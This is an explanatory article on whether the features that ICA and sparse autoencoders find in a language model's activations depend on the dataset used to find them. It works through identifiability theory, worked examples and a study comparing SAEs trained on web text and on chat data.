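# Do the features found in a neural network depend on the data used to find them?

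## How can data single out a set of features in a network?

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activation*. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts, usually assume that meaningful properties of the input correspond to directions in this space. For example, the further an activation extends along one direction, the more strongly the network represents that the text is in French. A *feature* is a direction that someone proposes corresponds to such a property.

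Researchers monitor features to detect a concept, and add or remove them to steer a model's output. The most common methods for finding features run the network on a large collection of text or images, store the activations and analyse their statistics. A different collection would have different statistics, so it might yield different features. Whether it does depends on how statistics can pick out a direction.

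### Directions and rotated axes

Individual neurons, the separate entries of the activation vector, are often poor candidates for features. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature may therefore be a direction that combines several neurons, and there are infinitely many such directions.

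A *basis* is the set of directions used to describe the activations. (Below, the term also loosely covers sets with more directions than dimensions.) Changing the basis changes a point's coordinates but not the point itself. For example, if a town is 3 km east and 4 km north of a crossroads, turning the axes by 45 degrees puts it about 4.95 km along one axis and 0.71 km along the other. The town is still 5 km away, and neither pair of numbers is more correct. When a rotated set of axes describes the activations equally well, so that nothing singles out one set, there is *rotational symmetry*.

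In the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the symmetry extends to the network's computation. Its layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If this vector is rotated, and the matching rotation is applied to every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the network still computes exactly the same function. *ARO* (2026) explains that this holds because the common normalisation step, which rescales the vector by its overall size, gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a rotation. The coordinates of the residual stream are in this sense arbitrary.

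The symmetry is less exact in trained networks than in theory. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some coordinate directions become special during training, and attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of coordinates. Separate scaling factors for each coordinate also tie the network to particular axes, as does the ReLU function inside many layers, which sets negative entries to zero one coordinate at a time. None of this shows that the special coordinates correspond to meaningful features. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that earlier work had not established what kind of direction these privileged axes select, and proposes the model's own prediction as a better reference direction. That direction comes from the network's output, whereas the methods discussed here use the shape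 of the cloud of activations.

### What variance cannot show

Suppose we *whiten* a cloud of two-dimensional activations by shifting it so that its mean is zero and rescaling it so that its variance is one in every direction, which also makes its two coordinates uncorrelated. Its covariance matrix, the table of the coordinates' variances and covariances, is now the identity matrix I. If we then apply any rotation Q, the mean is still zero and the covariance is QIQᵀ = I, so means and covariances alone cannot distinguish the original axes from the rotated ones.

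If the cloud is Gaussian (the bell curve in two dimensions), further measurements do not help. Its density is

p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The contour lines are circles, and a circle has no corners to line up with. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, put the same point as a count of equations. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian completely. In n dimensions the covariance matrix holds about n²/2 separate numbers, while a matrix that mixes n hidden signals into n observed ones has n² unknown entries.

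Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding axes by variance, picks the direction along which the data vary most. It works for a cloud shaped like an ellipse with two clearly different widths, provided that the hidden directions are at right angles to each other. It fails when the widths are equal. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) illustrates this with a square and a circle. Both have the same variance along both axes, so variance cannot orient either one. A method that tests for statistical independence can align with the square's sides, but no method can orient the circle.

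### What sparse signals add

We can replace the Gaussian cloud with one built from two independent hidden signals, or *sources*. Each source is zero on 90% of inputs, a on 5% and −a on the other 5%. Setting a to about 3.16 gives each source a variance of one, so this cloud is also white and has exactly the same covariance matrix as the Gaussian cloud, but its shape is quite different. On 81% of inputs both sources are zero and the point is at the centre. On 18% one source is nonzero and the point lies on one of the two axes. On the remaining 1% both are nonzero and the point is at a corner of a square.

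Measuring that visible difference requires a statistic beyond variance. *Non-Gaussianity* is any departure from the bell curve, and one measure of it is *excess kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance, minus three. For a Gaussian it is zero. For a three-valued source like the ones above, with probability p at each of the two non-zero values, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives it as (1 − 6p)/(2p), which is 7 when p is 5%. Projecting the cloud onto a direction at angle θ to the first source's axis gives the mixture s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, whose excess kurtosis is 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

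| Angle from the first source's axis | Variance, either cloud | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian cloud | Excess kurtosis, sparse cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 15° | 1 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 30° | 1 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 7.0 |

Variance is the same at every angle, but kurtosis peaks at exactly the two source axes. Someone who had never seen the sources could therefore find their directions by rotating the axes to maximize kurtosis.

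The drop in between occurs because mixing independent sources makes them more Gaussian. A sparse source is very often zero and occasionally far from it. An even mixture of two such sources gives each one less weight, so a spike in either is smaller in the mixture. The mixture is also zero less often, since either source can move it away from zero. Both changes bring its distribution closer to a bell curve. The effect grows with more sources, because sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian (the central limit theorem). An even mixture of 100 such sources has an excess kurtosis of only 0.07. We can therefore look for the sources by searching for the least Gaussian directions.

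Kurtosis is a convenient measure, but it can miss non-Gaussian sources. Forré points out that at p = 1/6, when a source is active on a third of inputs, its excess kurtosis is zero even though a three-valued variable is obviously not Gaussian. A search by kurtosis would not find such a source, but other measures of non-Gaussianity still could. The theorem below therefore requires non-Gaussian sources, with no condition on kurtosis.

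### Independent component analysis and its theorem

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the general form of this search. Its model is

x = As,

where x is the observed vector, s is a vector of hidden sources that are statistically independent of one another, and A is the mixing matrix. Each column of A is the direction along which one source enters the data. In the language of networks, x would be an activation, the columns would be feature directions, and the entries of s would measure how strongly each feature is present.

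The identifiability theorem, in the form that Forré credits to Comon's 1994 work, assumes that A is square and invertible and that the sources are independent, with none constant and at most one Gaussian. Under these assumptions, any other invertible matrix that also expresses x as a mixture of independent sources has the same columns as A, apart from their order, sign and scale. This removes the freedom to rotate. The remaining freedom is harmless, because the order of the sources is arbitrary and doubling a source while halving its column leaves x unchanged.

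Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. After whitening, A can only be a rotation or a reflection. If the coordinates after such a transformation were again independent, the logarithm of their joint density would be a sum of separate functions, one per coordinate, so all its mixed second derivatives would be zero. In terms of the original sources, this means AᵀDA must be diagonal, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the second derivative of each source's log-density. For a Gaussian that derivative is constant, so with white Gaussian sources D is a multiple of the identity and every rotation satisfies this condition. For non-Gaussian sources the derivative varies, and one can choose a point where all the entries of D differ. At such a point, AᵀDA is diagonal only if A reorders the axes or flips their signs.

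The same picture explains why a single Gaussian source is allowed. Two Gaussian sources form a round two-dimensional patch inside the data, and turning the axes within that patch makes no detectable difference. This can't happen with only one Gaussian source, because such a rotation needs two Gaussian axes.

The theorem guarantees that the probability distribution of x determines the columns of A if x is a mixture of independent sources. When x is an activation, its distribution depends on both the network and the inputs someone chose to feed it. Whether the sources are independent also depends on both. For example, two topics may appear independently in one corpus and nearly always together in another.

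### Sparse autoencoders

Square ICA can return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Many researchers think networks use more, a hypothesis called *superposition*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible example, in which two features share a single dimension. One feature can point in the positive direction and the other in the negative. If both are rarely active, they are seldom active at the same time. The sparser they are, the closer a decoder that reads positive and negative values separately comes to recovering both perfectly. A linear decoder can explain at most half the variance of each.

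The usual tool for finding features under this hypothesis is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. An entry, with its direction and the rule for when it is active, is a *latent*. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, a vector of length one, b is a constant offset, and fᵢ(x) is the strength with which latent i is active. An encoder computes these strengths by applying one weight matrix to x, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. They worked with a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

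ICA and this kind of dictionary learning are close relatives. Hyvärinen and colleagues see only two real differences between ICA and a probabilistic version of dictionary learning, namely that the latter has more components than dimensions and allows for noise. An SAE reaches for the same kind of structure through its training objective, or *loss*:

L(P) = E over x drawn from P of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ].

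The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises activity, and the constant λ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. (A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the activity penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input.) E is an average over P, a distribution of activations. If h is the part of the network up to the layer under study and D is the collection of inputs, then P is the distribution of h(t) when t is drawn from D. Changing either h or D therefore changes the function that the SAE is trained to minimise.

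In the example with two sparse sources, the activity penalty singles out the source axes, as kurtosis did before. A dictionary with four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, reconstructs the points perfectly however the axes are rotated. The squared term is therefore zero for every rotation, and minimising the loss means minimising the penalty. The penalty averages 0.20a per input if the latents lie along the source axes. It averages about 0.27a if they lie along the diagonals, because a point with one active source then needs two latents to describe it.

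Common features also count for more in the average than rare ones. Bricken and colleagues define a feature's *density* as the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and suspect that low-density features are harder for an SAE to find because they appear less often in its training data. They used 8 billion activation vectors partly in the hope of finding these features.

### Why the theorem does not carry over

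SAEs lack the guarantee that ICA has, and the surplus of directions is only part of the reason. Forré also states a theorem, due to Kagan and colleagues in 1973, that covers mixing matrices with more columns than rows. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two columns are parallel, the distribution of x still determines the directions. But the strengths of the sources cannot be computed from x by inverting A, because there are more unknowns than equations.

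The larger gap is between that model and what an SAE does. The SAE's loss doesn't require features to be independent, and features of real text are often inherently dependent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a general feature "blue" that should be active whenever "blue circle", "blue square" or "blue triangle" is. In the paper's theoretical model, SAEs fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap, but a general feature that overlaps with its own special cases tends to be absorbed into them. Good reconstruction isn't evidence that the directions are right either, since, as Shi and colleagues stress, different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such ambiguities unavoidable.

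*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) examines whether two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data from the same P would agree, up to the order and sign of their latents. This avoids the question of which features are true, which nobody can check in a real network. Standard SAEs often would not agree. The paper also proves that fixing the dictionary is not enough to guarantee agreement. For some dictionaries, a second encoder can reconstruct the data just as accurately while activating different latents for some inputs. Agreement nearly holds under certain conditions. For instance, the combinations of latents that occur in the data must be close to perpendicular, and every pair of latents must sometimes occur apart. These conditions apply to the dictionary and the data jointly, and the paper notes that its guarantee holds only for a particular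 P.

An SAE's dictionary can vary from one training run to the next, even on the same dataset. Anyone attributing a change in features to a change in dataset first has to account for that variation.

### Two distributions and two kinds of change

Two data distributions are involved. The *training distribution* consists of the inputs on which the network learned, and it shapes h. The *analysis distribution* consists of the inputs on which someone later collects activations, either to find features or to work out what they mean, and it supplies D. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, the language model trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and the SAE trained afterwards on the 8 billion activation vectors. They thought many features were universal and others were very likely peculiar to the dataset, meaning the text on which the language model had trained.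 Whether features are peculiar to the text used for analysis is a separate question, because one can change that text without changing the network's weights.

Changing the analysis distribution can have two effects. In a *coefficient shift*, the directions stay the same and only the frequency or strength of their activity changes. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script. On a corpus of English legal contracts, it would almost never activate, but its direction would remain in the dictionary. In a *basis shift*, the method returns different directions. If a new SAE were trained only on the contracts, nothing in its training would favor learning a latent for Arabic.

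The missing Arabic latent is a mild case, since a larger and more varied corpus would bring it back. Changing the data can also rotate the directions found. In the example of the two sparse sources, a second dataset could keep each source active on 10% of inputs, with the same values, but make the two always active together, with signs that remain independent. Each source's distribution is unchanged and the covariance matrix is still the identity, but every active point now lies on a diagonal. The average activity penalty is 0.20a for latents along the source axes and 0.14a for latents along the diagonals, so the SAE's loss is now lower for the diagonals. Kurtosis is also higher along the diagonals (17) than along the source axes (7). The best-fitting axes have turned by 45 degrees because the sources are no longer independent, and this requires no change to the network.

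One can detect a coefficient shift by running the same dictionary on new inputs, but detecting a basis shift requires fitting a new dictionary and comparing it with the original.

Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". The dependence on P suggests a more testable question, which is whether the same network yields the same directions on every reasonable dataset. If it does, there is a case for calling them features of the network. If the directions differ between datasets, they may belong only to the network paired with a distribution of inputs, or they may be patterns in the data that the network merely passed along.

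## When should two datasets give the same features?

Suppose we run one network on two collections of text and apply ICA separately to each set of activations. The identifiability theorem describes a case in which the two results must agree. Let the activations from dataset D follow

x = A s_D + μ_D,

where the mixing matrix A is the same for both datasets, while the sources s_D and the constant offset μ_D may differ. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian within each dataset, the theorem fixes the columns of A in both cases, and ICA returns the same directions twice.

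The datasets can otherwise be very different. A source could be active on 10% of the inputs in one and 0.1% in the other, or the distribution of its strengths could have a completely different shape. These coefficient shifts do not change the columns. The background can also differ. Forré proves that adding independent Gaussian noise, with any covariance, does not change which columns the data determine, as long as the sources are non-Gaussian and no two columns are parallel.

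Principal component analysis has no such stability unless the hidden directions are at right angles. If two independent sources have equal variance and their directions are 60 degrees apart, the first principal component lies 30 degrees from each. In a second dataset where the first source has four times the variance of the other, the component lies about 7 degrees from the first source's direction. ICA would return the two source directions for both datasets.

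### How the condition fails

The simplest failure occurs when a source doesn't vary in one of the datasets, because it is either never active or always active at the same strength. Such a source adds the same vector to every activation, so it becomes part of the offset and its column drops out of the model. In a corpus written entirely in French, for example, the analysis would find neither a direction for "this text is in French" nor one for Arabic. The remaining columns don't change, so a comparison of the two analyses would show a missing direction but no rotated ones.

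Two or more sources may be Gaussian in one dataset and not in the other. For example, the values along a direction that tracks formality might form two separate clusters in a corpus of contracts and text messages, and something close to a bell curve in a corpus of newspaper articles. Forré states a theorem about two mixing matrices that both reproduce the same data from independent, non-constant sources, where neither matrix has two columns parallel to each other. Any column of one matrix that is not parallel to a column of the other must belong to a Gaussian source. The columns for Gaussian sources can therefore differ between the two matrices, but the columns for non-Gaussian sources are the same up to scale.

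Exactly Gaussian sources are probably rare, but the directions of nearly Gaussian ones are also hard to recover from a finite sample. If two independent, whitened sources each have excess kurtosis k, the data has excess kurtosis k along the source axes and k/2 along the diagonals. With 10,000 samples of Gaussian data, the standard error of a kurtosis estimate is about 0.05. When k is 0.1, the difference between the axes and the diagonals is also only 0.05, so the source axes would be very hard to find at that sample size.

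Two sources can also always occur together in the data. For example, in a corpus of reviews from one website, every star rating might come with the words "verified purchase". If one source's strength is always a fixed multiple of the other's, the activations contain only the sum of their two columns in that proportion, and no method can recover the separate directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes this point for sparse dictionaries. If the two strengths vary separately, the plane that the directions span can be recovered from the data, but the best-fitting axes within it may rotate, as in the earlier example of two sources that were always active together.

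Finally, A itself may differ between datasets even though the network's weights are fixed, because the network's layers are not linear and x = As is at best an approximation. Suppose a network represented the year of an event as a position on an arc, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Nearly all the variation would be vertical in a dataset about a period where θ stays near zero, and horizontal in a dataset about a period where θ stays near 90 degrees. Analyses of the two datasets would return perpendicular directions for the same concept.

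Researchers disagree about how often networks do this. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) allows for such cases by modelling features that can occupy several dimensions and need several latents. Peng and colleagues argue that curved shapes can arise from one-directional features whose activity is correlated, and find small sets of latents that trace curves for dates and colour codes. If they are right, one larger A covers the whole arc and each dataset shows part of it.

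This distinction matters for whether features belong to the network alone. When a source is silent, Gaussian or tied in one dataset, the network still has that direction, but the dataset doesn't reveal it. If A differed between datasets, the network would be using different directions for different inputs.

### Mixing two domains

A single dataset usually contains several domains, such as code and conversation, so the mixing matrix A can differ between domains within one analysis. For example, take whitened two-dimensional activations from two domains. Two independent sources lie along the coordinate axes in the first domain and along axes rotated by 45 degrees in the second. Each source has variance one and excess kurtosis k.

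Let t be the angle of a direction, measured from the first axis. In domain A, as in the earlier example of two sparse sources, the excess kurtosis in that direction is k(cos⁴t + sin⁴t), which equals k(3 + cos 4t)/4. Domain B has the same curve shifted by 45 degrees. This reverses the sign of cos 4t, so the excess kurtosis there is k(3 − cos 4t)/4.

Now let a share a of the data come from domain B. Both domains have mean zero and variance one in every direction, so the mixture does too. Its average fourth power is the weighted average of the two domains' fourth powers, and its excess kurtosis is therefore also a weighted average:

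(1 − a) · k(3 + cos 4t)/4 + a · k(3 − cos 4t)/4 = k[3 + (1 − 2a) cos 4t]/4.

The table uses k = 3, which is the excess kurtosis of the Laplace distribution. Researchers often use this sharply peaked distribution to model sparse signals.

| Share of data from domain B | Excess kurtosis on A's axes | Excess kurtosis on B's axes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
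| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

As long as domain B supplies less than half the data, kurtosis is highest along A's axes. Even at a share of 40%, domain B does not change the resulting axes. Just above one half, the best axes jump by 45 degrees. At exactly one half, kurtosis is 2.25 in every direction, so it cannot determine their orientation, even though the data are clearly not Gaussian. If both sources have the same symmetric distribution, other measures cannot choose between the two pairs of axes either, because rotating the mixture by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged.

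The sudden jump depends on the 45-degree angle. If domain B's sources were turned by 20 degrees instead, a 20% share of data from B would move the best axes by about 3.3 degrees, which is correct for neither domain.

The share of data domain B must supply before its axes have the higher kurtosis also depends on how non-Gaussian each domain is. Suppose B's sources had an excess kurtosis of 30, roughly that of a three-valued source active on 3% of inputs, while A's still had 3. With the original 45-degree turn, B's axes would have the higher kurtosis once B supplied about 9% of the data. A small part of a corpus can therefore determine which axes are found if it is sparse enough.

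This example is only an illustration. In real networks, activations have thousands of dimensions and features of text are rarely independent, and the 45-degree turn is an assumption that keeps the algebra short. But in a real network too, a search for the least Gaussian axes always returns some axes, even if no single set fits all of the data.

### The same effect in natural sounds

Hearing research provides a real example that doesn't involve an artificial neural network. Auditory nerve fibres split sound into frequency bands, whose centres and widths change roughly exponentially with distance along the inner ear. To find out why, researchers can fit filters that encode recorded sounds as efficiently as possible, then compare them with the nerve's filters. The aim of this fitting is closely related to that of ICA.

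The filters depend on the recordings. Filters fitted to animal vocalisations resemble a Fourier transformation, which describes a sound using steady tones. Filters fitted to non-biological environmental sounds resemble a wavelet transformation, which uses short pulses for high frequencies and longer ones for low frequencies. Only filters fitted to both kinds of sound follow the scaling measured in the nerve.

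All of these differences come from the sounds, since no network is involved. If a neural network's activations largely preserved such sounds, a similar analysis of the activations could find the same differences, and a researcher might wrongly attribute them to the network. The example also shows how much the choice of mixture matters. Here researchers can use the nerve as an outside standard to judge which collection of sounds was relevant, but someone fitting features to a language model usually has no equivalent.

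### Making room for both sets of directions

The two-domain example forces a choice because it allows only two axes. An overcomplete dictionary does not have this limit, so a natural reply is to give it four directions, two for each domain. (In an SAE whose strengths are never negative, this would take eight latents, one for each end of the four lines.)

The reply works if the sources are sparse enough. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition in terms of the *spark* of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest set of directions in which one is a linear combination of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different exact descriptions that each use at most m directions. In the plane, any two of our four directions are independent, but any three are not, so the spark is 3. The condition therefore holds for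 m = 1 but not for m = 2, so descriptions are guaranteed to be unique only if one source is active at a time.

Otherwise, the sparsest description can assign an input to the wrong domain. When both of domain A's sources are active with equal strength, the activation lies on a diagonal, which is one of domain B's directions, so the sparsest description uses that single direction. With three-valued sources that are each active on 10% of inputs, this happens for one in 19 of domain A's active inputs. If they are each active on 1%, it happens for about one in 200.

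*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) also gives some reason to think that training would keep all four directions. It derives conditions that a dictionary must meet to be a local optimum of the usual SAE loss, assuming an ideal encoder. Features meet these conditions if each is inactive on at least half of the inputs and sometimes occurs alone, whatever the angles between their directions. Sparse sources from separate domains easily satisfy both requirements.

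So a dictionary trained on a mixture of domains need not learn compromises between their directions. But a dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and a language model may well have many more features than that. If it does, the dataset can change which features get a latent.

### Which features get a latent

Consider a feature that is active on a fraction p of inputs with strength s, and whose direction is roughly perpendicular to everything else in the dictionary. Without a latent for it, the squared error on those inputs is s². With a latent of strength f, the loss on them is (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = s − λ/2. The difference between the two is (s − λ/2)², provided that s is larger than λ/2. Averaged over all inputs, the latent therefore reduces the loss by

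p(s − λ/2)² ≈ ps²

when λ is small compared with s. The gain is approximately the feature's frequency multiplied by the square of its contribution to the activation.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* gives a more general version. It treats training as the problem of allocating N latents among features so as to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), subject to Σᵢ nᵢ = N,

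where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. This assumes that features occupy perpendicular parts of the space and that each latent serves only one of them, which the paper admits is not true in practice. The formula also adds something to the single-latent calculation. A common feature that occupies a curve or a surface can use many latents before another one stops being worthwhile, which leaves fewer for rare features.

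Suppose the concept "the user wants a shorter answer" occurs once in 100,000 tokens of web text and once in 100 tokens of chat, with the same direction and strength in both. Suppose also that a feature of this strength must occur at least once in 10,000 tokens to get a latent in a dictionary of the chosen size. An SAE trained on chat would then have a latent for the concept and an SAE trained on web text would not, although the network represents it identically in both.

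More web text would not change this. The concept would occur about 80,000 times in 8 billion web tokens, which is plenty to learn from, but its frequency would still be one in 100,000. A larger dictionary could help by lowering the cut-off. Adding a little chat data could also help, since the concept would reach the cut-off if chat made up just 0.9% of the tokens. Because a concept's contribution grows with the square of its strength, a concept about 3.2 times as strong could be ten times as rare and still get a latent.

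The cut-off depends on how many other features in the same data offer a larger gain, so the network and the dictionary's size do not determine it on their own. A concept could stay equally frequent and still lose its latent if the rest of the corpus becomes more varied.

### What theory guarantees for large dictionaries

Peng and colleagues prove a version of the frequency argument. They assume a fixed list of M directions, called atoms, and that every activation the network can produce is a sum of at most K of them with positive strengths. They therefore assume a common A. The directions must also be distinct enough that different sparse combinations do not nearly coincide. They then ask what happens when a dictionary with fewer than M latents, K of them active at a time, comes close to the best possible reconstruction on one dataset.

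Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the m most common. The theorem, which the paper names the recovery principle, is that a dictionary with m latents recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom, and that some latent is active on nearly the same inputs. The proof requires that, for any two atoms, each is active without the other on at least some fixed fraction of its occurrences. It also requires the strengths to vary over a range without bunching up.

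Two dictionaries trained on different datasets therefore share at least the atoms that pass the threshold in both datasets. This is the nearest equivalent of the ICA condition for overcomplete dictionaries. It does not require independence, but the shared atoms must be frequent and occur separately in both datasets.

The guarantee is weak in practice because T(m) adds up the whole tail of rare atoms. If a million atoms had no latent and each was active on one input in ten million, T(m) would be 0.1. The theorem would then cover only atoms active on at least C × 10% of inputs, which would exclude the chat concept above, at 1%. Peng and colleagues show that if the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls off as i^(−α), the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(1−1/α). For α = 2 and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is 128 multiplied by an unknown constant. In their simulations, SAEs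 recovered a much larger proportion, so the theorem probably understates the overlap considerably.

The dictionary also needs the right K, the number of latents active per input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reports a synthetic experiment with 128 known features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 and only 23.4% with K = 50. Another method in the experiment, Group Bias Adaptation, relies on assumptions about how often features are active. It recovered all of them when the assumed frequencies covered the true ones, and 3.9% when they did not. Two datasets can easily differ in how many features a typical token involves and in how common those features are, so a researcher who uses the same settings for both may get different directions even if the network's atoms are the same.

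None of this establishes that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues also prove that if atoms do exist and the inputs cover enough of their combinations, any exact dictionary that is as economical as the atoms must be identical to them. They concede that a sceptic could doubt the assumption that atoms exist because the conclusion is so strong. In their tests on two text-embedding models, between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched across datasets, compared with at most 15% of principal components. Missing matches alone do not refute the theory, since an atom may be too rare in one dataset. It would be much harder to explain why only one of two well-configured dictionaries recovered an atom that was clearly common in both datasets.

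### When features merge or split

A dictionary that is too small leaves features out. Peng and colleagues point out that it can also merge atoms that often occur together into a single direction, which they call a molecule. Which atoms occur together depends on the dataset, so this merging can produce a basis shift with no change in A.

They use the example of a "pet" atom with "dog" and "cat" atoms below it. We can put numbers on this by assuming that the three directions are perpendicular, all strengths equal one, and every pet is either a dog or a cat. If the dictionary has one latent for the whole family, its best direction mixes all three atoms. When 90% of the pets in a dataset are dogs, that direction is proportional to pet + 0.94 dog + 0.06 cat. When 90% are cats, the dog and cat weights swap. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.59, where 1 means identical and 0 means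 perpendicular. Peng and colleagues require at least 0.7 for a match, so they would count these as different features.

With two latents for the family, both datasets again give the same dictionary, with one latent for pet-plus-dog and one for pet-plus-cat. These latents reconstruct every input exactly, whatever the proportion of dogs. Neither dictionary contains a latent for pets in general, so agreement between datasets is not enough to show that a direction is one of the network's basic units.

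When a dictionary has three latents, Peng and colleagues expect a latent that is active for all pets to reappear alongside one for each animal. They prove this for families of features that are common enough, again assuming a suitable K. On this view, larger dictionaries should make the features found with different datasets more similar, because the tail T(m) shrinks to zero as m approaches M.

Dorrell's analysis, by contrast, implies that a parent and a child feature can't both remain in an optimal dictionary under a penalty on total activity. For two latents to both remain, the values that one takes while the other is inactive must cover a wide enough range, given the angle between their directions. A "labrador" latent is always zero when the "dog" latent is inactive, so its range is a single point. The condition then holds only if the angle is zero, which would make the two directions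 identical.

The splitting also has no natural stopping point. Describing an activation with two perpendicular latents of strength one takes 2 units of activity, while a single latent pointing at the activation takes only 1.41. Given enough latents, the loss is therefore lower when each combination has its own latent. Dorrell shows that in the limit the dictionary has a latent for every ray along which data lie, measured from the SAE's constant offset. The best offset also depends on the dataset. With perfect reconstruction, it is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Two very wide dictionaries would then agree only to the extent that their datasets share an offset and occupy the same rays.

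The two theories are compatible because they describe different objectives. Peng and colleagues study a limit on how many latents can be active at once, while Dorrell studies a penalty on how strongly they activate. Neither theory includes both. Peng and colleagues suggest that much of the splitting researchers have seen comes from forcing the dictionary to use too few latents per input. So the type of SAE and how strictly it enforces sparsity may affect whether a larger dictionary makes features less dependent on the data.

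Dorrell's condition can also be used to check a dictionary against a new dataset without training another one. If two latents violate the condition on the new data, the dictionary is not even a local optimum there, so an ideal dictionary fitted to those data would have to differ. Dorrell tried this on an SAE trained on web-text activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Among the roughly 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 sufficiently active latents, there were no violations on the training text or on English Wikipedia. There were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code, usually because one latent had become a special case of another. For instance, a latent that responds to French loan words, and is sparse on English text, was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical latent for words like "as" was active.

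Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. The condition also applies to an idealised SAE without the limits of a real encoder. A new SAE trained on English Wikipedia might therefore still learn a different dictionary from one trained on the web text.

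## How much does an SAE's dictionary change when only the dataset changes?

The direct test is to train two SAEs on the same layer of the same network, with different text for each, and compare them. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this with the middle of the 24 layers in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one SAE on web text from the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with various chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also formatted the web text as a user's message, so both SAEs saw the markers that surround a chat turn.

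Kissane and colleagues then tested each SAE on 20 samples of each kind of text. The table's last column shows how much the network's next-token prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
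| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

The web-text SAE and the chat SAE each explain about six percentage points less of the variance on the other's text than the SAE trained on that text, and they use more latents. This loss is moderate. The web-text SAE still captures most of the variation in chat activations, so much of what it learned carries over.

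### Rebuilding the refusal direction

A concept that appears on few tokens has little effect on these averages, so Kissane and colleagues also tested one concept separately. The *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues had identified in earlier work, is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of instructions. They then passed the same activations through each SAE and subtracted the averages again. The SAE's constant offset cancels out, so the rebuilt direction is

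r̂ = Σᵢ Δᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and Δᵢ is its average strength on harmful instructions minus its average strength on harmless ones. The chat SAE's version had a much higher cosine similarity to the true refusal direction than the web-text SAE's version.

Next, they kept only the k latents with the largest differences Δᵢ, positive or negative, and refitted the coefficients to match the true direction as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to beat a single latent from the chat SAE.

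Reconstructing the refusal direction from a single latent at angle θ to it leaves an error of 1 − cos²θ, as a fraction of the direction's squared length. With several mutually perpendicular latents, the error is 1 minus the sum of their cos²θ terms. So if the 32 web-text latents were perpendicular to each other, a typical one's cosine with the refusal direction would be at least √32, or about 5.7, times smaller than the single chat latent's.

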